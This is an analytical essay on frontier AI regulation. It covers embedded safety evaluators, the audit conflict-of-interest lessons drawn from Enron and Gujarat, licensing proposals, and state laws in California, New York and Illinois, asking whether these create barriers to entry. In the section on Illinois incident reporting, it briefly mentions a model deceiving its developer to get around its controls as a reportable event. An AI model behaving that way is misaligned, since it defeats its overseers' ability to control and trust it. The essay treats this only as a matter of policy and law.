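To solve the problem of access, Amodei promised in September 2026 to give a team of outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports. The evaluators would check whether a company follows its own safety commitments, report incidents, and examine how it trains its models as well as the finished products. Sam Altman soon said that OpenAI would do the same. The rest of Amodei's plan concerned coordination between companies and governments.

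Anthropic announced its first embedded evaluator, Accenture, on 18 September. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*, Anthropic will fund the work directly, though it says the money should eventually come from governments or a common pool. On the same day, more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, published a letter saying that, for such evaluators to be independent, frontier companies should not own or govern them or have other significant business with them, and the evaluators' pay should never depend on their findings.

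Accenture appears to fail the test because it has other business with Anthropic. In December 2025 it agreed to train 30,000 consultants to help its clients adopt Claude, days after making a similar deal with OpenAI, according to Constellation Research's *Anthropic, OpenAI look to Accenture for partner scale* (2025). Anthropic said that the two firms would also invest together in a centre for designing new products with Claude. If Accenture reported that Claude was unsafe, it would be warning its own clients against something it sells. The American Conservative focused on METR's donors and the $1 billion, but this commercial partnership is a more direct conflict of interest than either.

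METR's arrangement, announced on 15 October, is better protected. Six of its staff received company laptops, office space and access to internal tools, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. METR uses its own money. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) explains that Anthropic has sorted its evaluators into three levels:

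- At the lowest, groups such as SecureBio, which works on biological risks, do narrow reviews and need Anthropic's approval to publish.
- At the middle level, evaluators see more and can publish without approval.
- At the highest, which only METR has reached, they also get access close to an employee's.

Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes. It can require redactions in a few predefined categories, but METR may say publicly whether it thinks the redactions were justified. This is a large change from a few years ago, when METR said in *Clarifying METR's auditing role* that it had only piloted "informal" evaluations with the companies and had no formal agreements for access.

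The promise has been only partly kept, as Mowshowitz complained. METR's staff cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or details of how Anthropic's models are built. The first two exclusions are ordinary, but the third may matter to someone assessing how a model was trained. McCandlish said that work on the November report on Anthropic's speed had begun well before the new terms, so the report does not show how well they work. OpenAI's October exercise with METR and Redwood was useful, but it lasted three weeks and was not ongoing access.

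Anthropic compares its scheme to bank supervision, in which government examiners work permanently inside the largest banks. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs objected in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab", while large banks have rotating teams of examiners. The shortage of people would be easier to fix than the evaluators' dependence on Anthropic. A bank examiner has legal authority, and the bank cannot replace or remove him. Anthropic chose METR, decided what METR could see and could presumably end the arrangement.

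### Lessons from auditing

Companies have paid their own financial auditors for more than a century, and legislators have tried several ways to limit the resulting conflict of interest. Before Enron collapsed in 2001, its auditor, Arthur Andersen, earned slightly more from selling it other services, such as consulting, than from auditing it. In 2002 Congress banned auditors from selling many such services to the listed companies they audit. It also required the partner in charge of an audit to change every five years, and gave the choice of auditor to a committee of the company's independent directors. To inspect audit firms, it created a board funded by compulsory fees on listed companies and brokers. The European Union goes further by generally requiring large listed companies to change audit firms after ten years, with some extensions allowed.

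The ban on selling other services would rule out Accenture's present role. It might also be a problem for METR, which helped develop the kind of safety policy that Anthropic and other developers later adopted. METR may find it awkward to conclude that such policies do not work, just as an auditor who designed a client's accounts would be in a poor position to criticize them.

Rotation is harder to apply because so few qualified evaluators exist. ChinaTalk refers to METR's "monopoly on trust". If the law made Anthropic replace METR every few years, the replacement might know less or have closer business ties to the company. Rotating the six people inside Anthropic would be more practical and make them less likely to become attached to their hosts.

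None of these rules stops a company from choosing its auditor, at least through its directors. Having a regulator assign the auditor would, and environmental auditing provides good evidence for doing so. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories used to hire and pay the auditors who measured their pollution, and the auditors often reported readings just below the legal limit. The economist Esther Duflo and colleagues ran an experiment, published in 2013, in which some factories got a randomly assigned auditor. A central fund paid these auditors a fixed fee, and other inspectors rechecked some of their measurements. The assigned auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard, and their factories then polluted less. The experiment changed several things at once, so it does not show how much of the improvement came from assignment alone. A pollution reading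 is also easier to recheck than a judgement about whether an AI system might deceive its makers.

A government could charge frontier AI developers a compulsory fee and assign evaluators from an approved list. The money would still come from the industry, but no company could withhold it after a bad report. The main obstacle in the United States is that no agency has the staff to choose evaluators well. ChinaTalk puts the federal AI testing centre's funding at $10 million, while METR raised commitments of about $71 million in six months.

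Public control would not guarantee independence either. Inspectors at the Minerals Management Service worked for the government and still took gifts from oil companies. An administration that disliked Anthropic could also assign it a hostile evaluator. This is a real possibility because the president's former AI adviser has accused the company of fear-mongering. A regulator could reduce that risk by assigning evaluators at random, as in Gujarat, and by letting them publish without approval from the regulator or the company.

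## Whether licences and release approval keep new firms out

An evaluator's report affects competition more if someone can use it to stop a release. The licence Altman proposed would have given an agency that power, and in June 2026 Anthropic asked the US government to take a version of it. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* predicted that critics would accuse the company of proposing strict rules "to lock in its own dominance". Such rules are permission measures, which should be the safety laws most likely to create entry barriers.

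### Cost, delay, uncertainty and refusal

Much of the cost of complying with a licence is the same for companies of any size, because every applicant needs lawyers, records and people to run the tests. A large firm can spread this cost over more revenue, which gives it an advantage over small competitors even if nobody intended that.

Delay also hurts newcomers more than incumbents. An incumbent can keep selling its current model while an agency examines the next one, but a start-up with nothing on the market pays its staff from its investors' money until the agency decides. Vague rules make the wait riskier. If a law forbids "unacceptable" risks without explaining how to measure them, an applicant has to guess which tests will satisfy the agency. A company that has won approval for several models will guess better than one applying for the first time.

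Paperwork won't keep out a competitor with a billion dollars, so the most serious obstacle is an official's power to refuse approval. He might refuse because an incumbent has lobbied him, or merely because he is cautious. People will blame him if he approves a model that causes a disaster, but few will notice if he blocks a good one. Such caution would also hold back incumbents' new models, though not the ones they already sell.

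A hypothetical example shows how much a company's size matters. Suppose a compliance programme costs $2 million a year. That is 40% of a start-up's $5 million budget but only 0.02% of an incumbent's $10 billion in revenue. If the rule applies only to companies with at least $500 million in revenue, the start-up pays nothing, and the programme costs any company that must comply at most 0.4% of its revenue. If approval takes 90 days, a firm with enough cash for one year uses about a quarter of it while waiting.

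Few companies would stop growing to stay below the threshold if the programme cost 0.4% of revenue, though Americans for Prosperity feared they would. A $50 million programme, however, would be a real handicap for a company that had just become large, because it would take 10% of revenue at the threshold and 0.5% of the incumbent's.

The example treats compliance as a fixed cost, although a company that releases more models has more to test. It also leaves out that a licence might help an unknown company by showing customers that someone has checked its model. Its biggest omission is the risk that the agency refuses approval. If a start-up spends $1 billion on a model and there is a 10% chance that the agency will reject it permanently, the expected loss is $100 million, or 50 times the yearly cost of the programme.

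### Evidence from privacy law and medical devices

No country has licensed frontier models long enough to measure the effect on competition, so the evidence has to come from other kinds of regulation. The best-known case is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU privacy law enforceable from 25 May 2018. The GDPR gave websites a reason to use fewer outside vendors to sell advertising, count visitors and host videos, because these vendors usually handle personal data.

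Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022), in *Privacy & market concentration*, examined which vendors the websites dropped. They scanned 27,303 popular sites up to 14 times between May and December 2018, starting just before the deadline, and recorded the vendors each homepage contacted. They used a connection that appeared to come from France so that the sites would treat the visitor as protected by the law.

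One week after the deadline, the average site used about 15% fewer vendors, and most of the fall had happened within days. Large vendors lost less than small ones, so the market became more concentrated. Johnson and colleagues measured concentration with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which adds up the squares of the vendors' market shares and runs from almost zero to 10,000 for a monopoly. The index rose by 17% overall, from 146 to 171, and by 25% in advertising. Sites that had used both Google's advertising platform and a competitor, and then dropped one of them, kept Google 98.9% of the time. Among vendors other than Google and Facebook, concentration fell slightly.

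By the end of 2018 overall concentration had returned to where it started, though advertising was still 6.3% more concentrated. Johnson and colleagues trust their first-week results more than these later ones. They had no control group, because the law also changed how sites outside Europe behaved, so they could only compare the same sites before and after the deadline. Websites had been adding vendors for years, and that growth would have hidden some of the law's effect as the months passed. The rebound may also have happened because websites learned that they could ignore the law, since regulators did not fine anyone in this industry until the end of 2020. If so, the rebound is weak evidence of how a rule that officials enforce would affect concentration.

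The study applies only partly to AI licensing. The GDPR did not require anyone to get approval, so the study is evidence about compliance costs and legal uncertainty, not about the effects of delay or refusal. It also measured vendors' market shares by the number of sites that used them, and did not measure prices or how many new firms entered.

The way the market became more concentrated may carry over best to AI. Websites rather than regulators dropped the small vendors, perhaps because the large ones had better products or seemed less likely to get them into legal trouble. A hospital that fears being sued might choose a model from OpenAI over one from a start-up for the same reasons. A threshold that exempts start-ups would not prevent this. It might make it worse, because the exempt company would have no certificate to show the hospital.

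Medical devices are a closer comparison for delay. In *Innovation under regulatory uncertainty* (2017), the economist Ariel Dora Stern found that the first company to seek approval for a new type of high-risk device spent 34% longer (7.2 months) in the American approval process than the companies that followed. The novelty of the technology explained little of the gap, but waits became much shorter after the regulator published objective guidelines. Small firms were less likely to go first, as one would expect if they could not afford the wait.

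Applied to AI, this evidence counts against the capture charge. The first company to reach a dangerous new capability is usually one of the leaders, so it would face the longest review. A newcomer catching up a year later might find the standard already settled. The leader would still have an advantage if the agency had modelled its standard on the leader's product, as Gurley said happened with Epic's medical records.

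### Six proposals compared

Microsoft published *Governing AI: A Blueprint for the Future* nine days after Altman's testimony. It proposed that a new agency license highly capable foundation models and the data centres that run them. Microsoft is one of the largest operators of such data centres, so the second licence would have applied to a business where it was already well established. In July 2023 Anderljung and colleagues discussed licensing as one option and suggested 10^26 FLOP of training compute as a possible starting point.

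Senators Blumenthal and Hawley, who had led the hearing in May, released a one-page framework that September. An independent body would license companies that develop sophisticated general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, or models for high-risk uses, such as facial recognition. To hold a licence, a company would have to test models before release, manage their risks and report incidents. The framework did not exempt small companies. Both senators had warned about capture, and they wanted strict conflict-of-interest rules for the body's staff. Those rules would not reduce the cost of licensing for a start-up that sells facial recognition.

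The newer proposals are more specific about who has to comply. Anthropic published its *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) in June. In July, Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) in the U.S. House of Representatives. Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act at the same time, and Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) describes its terms.

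| Proposal | Coverage | Power to block | Approval needed before release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, May 2023 | Highly capable foundation models and the data centres that run them | A new agency could refuse a licence | Yes |
| Anderljung and colleagues, July 2023 | Foundation models that may have dangerous capabilities, perhaps above 10^26 FLOP | An authority could refuse release, and possibly training | Only under the licensing option |
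| Blumenthal and Hawley, September 2023 | General-purpose models like GPT-4, and models for high-risk uses | An independent body could refuse a licence | Yes |
| Anthropic, June 2026 | Developers that use over 10^25 FLOP and have over $500 million in yearly AI revenue or $1 billion in yearly AI research spending | An agency could stop releases after certain violations, directly or through a court | No |
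| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Developers of models above 10^26 FLOP, with more duties for larger companies | The Commerce Secretary could suspend a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk | No |
| AI Kill Switch Act, July 2026 | Systems that cost over $100 million to train and earned at least $500 million the year before | The Department of Homeland Security could order a slowdown or shutdown after an incident | No |

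Two of the 2023 proposals would have made developers wait for approval, and the third discussed such a requirement. The 2026 proposals would let a developer release a model unless someone stops it. This difference matters more to a new firm than any of the compliance costs. The charge of regulatory capture through barriers to entry therefore best fits the Blumenthal and Hawley framework, which required prior approval and set no minimum size, although no company wrote it.

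Anthropic lists four violations that would allow an agency to act. Three are failing to publish reports, hiring an evaluator who is unqualified or not independent, and giving the evaluator too little time or access. The other is a risk assessment or evaluation that finds a significant risk of catastrophic harm. The agency could then fine the company, forbid it to release more models until it had corrected the problem and, in extreme cases, restrict models already in use. Anthropic also offers ways to limit this power, such as making the agency sue first or forbidding it to act on its own assessment of the risk. It presents these as options for legislators, so a law based on the framework could be much harsher or milder than Anthropic would like.

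Limiting the agency's judgement in this way would make the evaluator's judgement more important. A new developer would need an evaluator the agency accepts, and if METR were one of only a few, its schedule could delay a release even though no official had decided to delay it. A rival of Anthropic that received a bad report would also cite METR's funding as a reason to doubt the report.

The FRONTIER Act does contain licences, but they are for the evaluators. Its duties for developers come in three levels:

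- Any company that trains a model above 10^26 FLOP must publish a report on each new model and tell the government about serious incidents.
- A company that over three years has also had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development must publish a safety framework and pay for a yearly audit.
- Above $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending, it must also hire a licensed evaluator.

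The Foundation for American Innovation's *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best* points out that the second-level audit checks only whether a company follows its own framework, while the third-level evaluator judges whether the company's safety practices are adequate.

A company at the second level "may not develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model without filing a statement and paying a fee. This requirement is less like a licence than it sounds, because the statement contains only names, addresses, owners and contacts, and the bill gives the official who receives it no power to reject it.

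The emergency power is a permission measure, and it applies to frontier developers of any size. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office, a provisional order to suspend a model would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the Secretary made a new finding of imminent danger. The developer could demand a hearing, at which the Secretary would have to justify the order, and then go to court. Even so, the two orders together could last 135 days, and a start-up with one year's funding would use more than a third of its cash in that time. An official who wanted to harm a particular company could do so before a court stopped him, but he would have to state in writing what catastrophe he expected.

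The proposals also differ in how they treat a rich newcomer. A start-up might spend $1.2 billion a year on research and train a model above 10^26 FLOP before it has sold anything. Under Anthropic's framework it would have every duty that Anthropic has. Under the FRONTIER Act it would only have to publish reports and disclose incidents until it had earned $50 million. The AI Kill Switch Act would not apply to it at all until its system had earned $500 million in a year. Mowshowitz thinks the $500 million threshold is a mistake because even an established company's new model would start out exempt, and he considers a model's first day the most dangerous.

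According to Fortune, Amodei says that Anthropic tries hard to make proposals that slow down frontier companies while "*advantaging* smaller competitors". Anthropic's framework does exempt small competitors, but its spending test would cover the few start-ups rich enough to challenge Anthropic soon. There is a good safety reason for this, since a model can be dangerous even if its developer has no customers. Still, the spending test is the most plausible entry barrier in the framework.

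### "A DMV for AI"

In August 2026 Sacks objected that any agency for AI would be "a DMV for AI", a reference to the state motor vehicle departments that Americans associate with long waits for a driving licence. Fortune reports that he predicted "long queues as AI models wait for testing and approval" and said the queues would handicap the United States against China.

A motor vehicle department has millions of applicants, whereas the R Street Institute counts only about 16 companies at or near the frontier. If each released four models a year, an agency would have about 64 to examine. But it might have almost nobody to examine them, since the existing federal testing centre is so small. The queue Sacks describes is therefore plausible, but the remedy would be to hire more examiners, or to let a model go ahead if the agency missed a deadline.

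In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei describes the same problem in medicine. He says that a new drug typically spends seven to eight years in the regulatory process and that a flood of drugs discovered with AI would "jam or overload this system". He also expects AI to speed up AI development, so he has reason to worry that an agency for AI models would be overloaded too.

A queue for release approval would support Sacks's charge of regulatory capture against Anthropic only if newcomers had to wait longer than established developers or suffered more from waiting. A start-up with little cash probably would suffer more.

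The objection also applies better to the 2023 proposals than to the one Sacks was attacking. Amodei wants the government to be able to block or reverse a release, as the Federal Aviation Administration can ground an aircraft. But Anthropic's framework does not require a developer to wait for government consent.

Fortune's AI editor, Jeremy Kahn, answered Sacks by comparing AI companies with restaurants. San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants, although a sandwich shop there has to comply with more rules than federal law imposes on OpenAI. This shows that regulation and competition can coexist, but restaurants cost so little to open that thousands would survive even burdensome rules. Amodei's own comparison, with aircraft, is closer but less reassuring. Two companies, Boeing and Airbus, build most of the world's large airliners. This is probably due more to the cost of developing an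 airliner than to certification, but frontier AI has the same high costs. The FAA also let Boeing's employees do much of the work of certifying the 737 MAX, and two of these aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. An approval system can evidently be both expensive for newcomers and lenient towards an incumbent, as Marcus warned the Senate.

China is a poor example for Sacks. Kahn notes that it already has stricter rules than the United States on labelling AI-generated content. Since August 2023 it has also required companies to pass a security assessment and register before offering the public a generative AI service that could influence opinion. The authorities had registered 302 services by the end of 2024. The assessments mostly cover political content, many of the services are probably built on other companies' models, and the count omits services that failed the assessment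 or never applied. But approval before release has not left the Chinese market to a handful of firms.

For now, no American developer needs permission to release a model. The executive order President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, begins by rejecting "overly burdensome regulation". According to Built In's *Trump’s AI Oversight Executive Order, Explained*, the order states that it creates no "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. It instead sets up a voluntary scheme in which, according to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, a developer may give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to trusted partners.

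Trump had planned to sign a broader version of the order in May. He reportedly changed his mind after calls from Sacks and other technology leaders (Mitchell 2026, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*). The May draft had also ruled out mandatory licensing, according to Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, so the callers cannot have removed a licensing requirement from it. Licensing may still have had support inside the administration, since some officials had earlier talked of an "FDA for AI".

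Ruling out licences did not stop the administration from temporarily restricting foreign access to Anthropic's Fable 5 in the same month, according to Fortune. The FRONTIER Act would let federal officials restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk only through its emergency procedure, which would give the developer a hearing and access to a judge. Anthropic therefore has a reason unrelated to its competitors to want such a statute.

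### Whether the thresholds would creep down

Many critics accept that today's proposals exempt start-ups but expect officials to extend the rules to smaller companies later. According to an early analysis that Mowshowitz describes, the FRONTIER Act would not kill open-source AI but was still awful, because the regulator could move the thresholds.

But the official in charge "may by regulation increase" the thresholds for compute, revenue and spending, and the bill gives her no power to lower them. *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office* makes the same point. She would have to review the figures at least every two years and decide whether to raise them. This protects small developers, but as training methods improve, developers will need less compute to build a model of a given capability. A dangerous model might one day fall below the compute threshold, and only Congress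 could lower it.

Anthropic wants an agency to review the criteria every year but does not say whether they may be tightened, loosened or both. It adds that thresholds based on capability may make sense in future, because the compute needed to train a dangerous model may fall. This is a sensible response to the weakness in the FRONTIER Act, but it also gives the critics' prediction some basis in Anthropic's own proposal. U.S. Congress' *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024), a bill that did not pass, proposed a compromise in which the Commerce Secretary would recommend changes to the definition at least every two years, based on what models could do, and Congress would decide whether to adopt them.

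Inflation and cheaper chips also bring more companies above a fixed threshold each year. Anthropic would adjust the revenue threshold it proposes for inflation, and the FRONTIER Act's power to raise its limits could account for both inflation and cheaper chips.

Banking history suggests that thresholds may also rise over time. The Dodd-Frank Act, which Andreessen used as his example of capture, imposed stricter supervision on banks with at least $50 billion in assets. In 2018, after mid-sized banks had lobbied for relief, Congress raised the main threshold to $250 billion. Silicon Valley Bank, which had lobbied for the change, failed in 2023 with about $200 billion in assets. Companies just above a threshold have a strong reason to lobby for a higher one, while those just below it want to keep it. In theory the largest companies could lobby for a lower one to burden smaller competitors, though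 OpenAI and Anthropic did not do so over SB 1047.

State law may be the more likely route to rules on smaller companies. As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would have stopped states from imposing new catastrophic-risk disclosure, audit and incident-reporting duties on developers. According to Broadband Breakfast, Trahan published a summary on 19 November of a revised version that would let stricter state laws survive, but she had not released the text. Under that version, a state could apply its own rules to smaller companies. Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January, but Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) warns that divided government makes the scope and timing of any law uncertain.

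### If training already costs a billion dollars

Some people, including the economist whom Wei and colleagues interviewed, think the argument about entry barriers is irrelevant because the cost of computing has already excluded small firms. Amodei likewise says that AI naturally concentrates economic power because powerful models need so much computing to train and run.

This answers the complaint about paperwork well. A company at the FRONTIER Act's second level has spent at least $1 billion in three years, and $2 million a year would add at most 0.6% to that. Most start-ups that build products on other companies' models would never reach the compute threshold, and some challengers would also stay below it. DeepSeek's V3, which brought the Chinese company close to the frontier in December 2024, used roughly 3 × 10^24 FLOP by a standard estimate, less than a third of Anthropic's threshold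 and about a thirtieth of the FRONTIER Act's.

High training costs are a poor answer to the complaint about refusal, because the more a model costs to train, the more its developer loses if an official forbids its release. Suppose investors put $1 billion into a model that has a 90% chance of approval and is worth nothing without it. To break even on average, they would need an approved model to return $1.11 billion. An incumbent faces the same risk with each new model, but it has other products to pay for a failure and a record that may reassure the agency. High training costs therefore make a discretionary licence a bigger obstacle for the few newcomers who could afford to compete.

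An agency could reduce the loss by deciding before training starts, when the developer has spent little. But it would then know almost nothing about what the model could do. It would do better to publish the tests in advance and let a developer that fails fix its model and try again. Stern's evidence from medical devices suggests that published standards shorten the wait for approval, and a start-up could run the tests itself before it applied. The agency would still need advice on which tests to publish, and the people who know most about testing frontier models work for the incumbents or depend on them for access.

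## Whether the charge fits reporting, audits and compute records

Under a law that only requires developers to report on their models, a cautious or hostile regulator cannot block a start-up's billion-dollar model. The start-up may still have to pay for paperwork and auditors, and disclose information it would rather keep secret. Since 2023 the federal government and three states have adopted measures of this kind, and researchers have proposed others. Whether the charge of capture through barriers to entry fits these measures depends on who bears these smaller burdens.

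### Reports to the federal government

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 in October 2023. It relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president demand information from industry for national defence. A company that trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, or planned to, had to tell the government about the training, the security of the model's weights and the results of its safety tests. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report each cluster's location and computing power, but neither they nor the companies training models had to wait for the government to respond before going ahead.

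In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed making the reports quarterly. It thought at most 15 companies were above the thresholds, and estimated that the reports would take about 5,000 hours a year in total. For 15 companies, that is an average of 333 hours each, or about two months of one employee's time. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, in January 2025, before the rule was final.

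Andreessen Horowitz and other investors complained to Biden within days of the order that its definition of a covered model was too broad and would burden small companies and open-source developers. The general definition started at tens of billions of parameters, which some open models had already reached. But the duty to report depended on the compute threshold, which no publicly known model had reached at the time. The investors were therefore objecting to what the Commerce Department might do later, since the order let it change the threshold.

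### Customer checks by cloud companies

Banks have to verify who their customers are and report suspicious ones. Janet Egan and Lennart Heim's *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023) proposed a similar duty for companies that rent out computing power. A provider would identify any customer that bought enough to train a frontier model, keep records and report high-risk customers to the government. Egan and Heim wanted the threshold to change with the technology, so that the scheme would not burden developers far from the frontier.

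The records are a monitoring measure, and a start-up would spend almost nothing to prove its identity. But Egan and Heim also saw it as an advantage that a government can have rented computing cut off at any time, whereas it cannot easily take back a chip that someone has bought. A power to cut off a customer is a permission measure, even if it begins as record-keeping.

Customer checks also affect developers unequally. Google trains its models in its own data centres and has no provider to check it, while a newcomer usually has to rent computing power. Biden's order partly reduced this disparity by requiring the owners of large clusters to report them. There is little sign that the leading developers wanted customer checks to use against competitors, since Anthropic asked California's legislators to remove such a rule from SB 1047.

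### Three state laws with a common core

Governor Newsom signed the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) that September, and New York enacted its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December. Governor JB Pritzker signed the third law, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), in July 2026. The Illinois law closely follows the definitions and thresholds of the other two, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), so its text is a good guide to how all three work.

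Anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 operations is a frontier developer and must publish a report with each new model. A developer with revenue of $500 million or less only has to list its website, a way to contact it, and the model's release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and any restrictions on those uses. Most companies would put these facts on a product page anyway.

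A developer with more revenue than that, counting its affiliates, must also publish a framework that explains how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. The Illinois law defines these as risks of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of doing over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The developer must follow the framework, summarize its risk assessments for each new model, and regularly send the state a summary of the risks from using its models internally.

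All frontier developers must report serious incidents, within 72 hours in Illinois and New York and within 15 days in California. The Illinois attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, but only from large developers.

New York's law became weaker before it took effect. The bill the legislature first passed would have banned developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The final version dropped this ban but kept the disclosure requirements.

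Of the three states, only Illinois requires an audit, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). From 2028, each large developer must hire an independent third party every year to check whether it has complied with the law. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the findings. The auditor must examine the developer's internal controls and disclose its own conflicts of interest. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report. OpenAI, which had accepted SB 53 without endorsing it, endorsed the Illinois law, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*.

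### Two California laws about auditors

California does not require frontier developers to undergo a safety audit, but in September 2026 it passed two laws about the people who conduct AI audits. *SB 813* (GovBuddy, 2026) requires a state agency to set criteria by 2028 for designating "independent verification organizations", which are auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. Sen. Jerry McNerney's office called this a first-in-the-nation framework for independent assessments in its press release *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*. But SB 813 expressly lets developers choose not to hire one of these organizations.

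The other law has more force. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), from 2029 only registered auditors may offer, sell or conduct the audits the law covers, broadly those of a company's compliance with state AI law. These auditors must pay an annual fee and follow rules on independence.

Few of these measures have a published cost estimate, and the one for AB 1405 concerns the state's costs, not the developers'.

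| Measure | Who is covered | Main duty | Published cost estimate | Did critics call it capture? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110, October 2023 to January 2025 | Developers above 10^26 operations, owners of very large clusters | Report training, security and test results | About 5,000 hours a year for all companies together | Investors said it would burden small companies and open source |
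| Customer checks, proposed in 2023 | Companies that rent out computing on a frontier scale | Identify large customers, keep records, report high-risk ones | – | Not prominently |
| California SB 53 | Developers above 10^26 operations, with more duties above $500 million in revenue | Publish safety information, report incidents | – | Yes, David Sacks |
| New York RAISE Act | Much the same | Much the same | – | Opponents mostly said it would harm innovation |
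| Illinois SB 315 | Much the same | The same, plus a yearly audit for large developers | – | Not prominently |
| California SB 813 | Auditors that seek a state designation | Meet criteria for expertise and independence | – | Not prominently |
| California AB 1405 | Anyone who sells audits of compliance with state AI law | Register, pay a fee, follow independence rules | $5–10 million a year for the state agency, for an earlier version | Not prominently |

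### Why the entry-barrier charge is weaker here

These measures do not require an official's approval, the part of licensing that could harm a newcomer most. A start-up that has trained a model can publish one page of facts about it and release it the same day. Even Illinois's large developers do not need approval, though they must file a statement identifying themselves and their main owners in order to operate.

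The duties also fall mainly on incumbents. A rich newcomer with no customers would escape the audit, because the Illinois requirement is based on revenue, not spending. That may be a mistake for safety, but it is hardly a barrier to entry.

Published information can even help competitors. A company about to train its first frontier model could copy Google's method for deciding whether a model is too dangerous to release instead of inventing its own. But developers may redact trade secrets, and the state laws do not make them publish the training data and architecture that a rival would most like to see. Illinois also exempts incident reports from its freedom of information law, and from 2029 the public will get only a yearly summary that names no company, so officials will learn more from the reports than a developer's competitors will.

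Officials may still not learn enough from reporting and audits. Neel Guha, Christie Lawrence and colleagues, lawyers and computer scientists mostly at Stanford, warned in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (2023) that disclosure, registration, licensing and auditing could each fail to do what its supporters wanted. Disclosure achieves little if nobody can check what a company says. A registry needs a definition of AI that excludes most software. Licensing and auditing need agreed standards for judging a model, which did not exist, and licensing could also protect incumbents. Guha and colleagues thought governments would do better to learn which dangers were real by collecting reports of harmful incidents, and to oversee the private auditors who check companies' claims.

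The states have since done some of both, but Illinois defines an incident narrowly. Theft of a model's weights or loss of control counts only if somebody dies or is injured. The breach of Hugging Face in July 2026 caused no reported injuries and presumably did far less than $1 billion of damage. OpenAI would have to report a breach like that only if its models had also deceived the company to get around its controls. The deception would have to occur outside a test designed to provoke it, and in a way that showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe. A government that wants early warning of catastrophes would surely want to hear about such a breach.

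The penalties are small too. A $1 million fine is at most 0.2% of annual revenue for any company subject to it, and much less for OpenAI or Google. These are reasons to suspect that companies used their influence to weaken the rules rather than to keep competitors out.

### Audit fees for a company that has just grown

Audits are probably the most expensive duty in the state laws, and much of their cost is fixed. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, Khan (2026) criticized a federal proposal with similar audits, calling the audits a "tollbooth" that a start-up reaches when it tries to enter the frontier tier. She argued that whether the audits protect incumbents depends on where the threshold is and who pays.

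The Illinois requirements apply to a company once its revenue passes $500 million, which may be years after it trained its first frontier model. Even a $2 million compliance programme would then take only 0.4% of its revenue. This is a handicap against a competitor with $50 billion in revenue, but it is hard to imagine a company giving up frontier development because of it.

Finding an auditor could be harder than paying for one. The auditor must have experience working with experts in frontier safety, and Khan thinks few qualified firms exist. A company that has just crossed the threshold has 90 days before the duty begins. If OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have already hired the good auditors, the new company may have to accept a poor one or pay a great deal.

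Illinois also requires each large developer to pay a "pro rata share" of the agency's costs of running the scheme, but the law does not specify what the share is based on. If the agency divides the bill equally, the smallest of them will pay as much as the largest. If it spent $5 million a year and there were five large developers, each would owe $1 million, or another 0.2% of revenue for a company at the threshold. Basing the share on revenue would remove the advantage that an equal split gives the largest companies.

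AB 1405 makes the entry-barrier charge more plausible, but for auditors rather than developers. It requires auditors to register, and it exempts public accountants and accounting firms that meet certain conditions from some of the reporting and independence rules. The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405* (2025) reported that an earlier version would cost the state agency between $5 million and $10 million a year. If 100 auditors registered and their fees covered the whole amount, each would pay $50,000 to $100,000 a year. A large accounting firm could easily pay that, but a group of four researchers might decide not to enter the business, leaving developers with fewer auditors to choose from.

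Exempting accountants has some justification, since their state board already regulates them. But accountants are experts in checking whether a company follows its written procedures, and a developer can follow all of its procedures and still have a dangerous model.

### Who writes the standards that auditors apply

Auditors in Illinois will largely compare a company with its own framework, which must explain how the company incorporates national and international standards and "industry-consensus best practices". At the frontier, that consensus is among a handful of companies.

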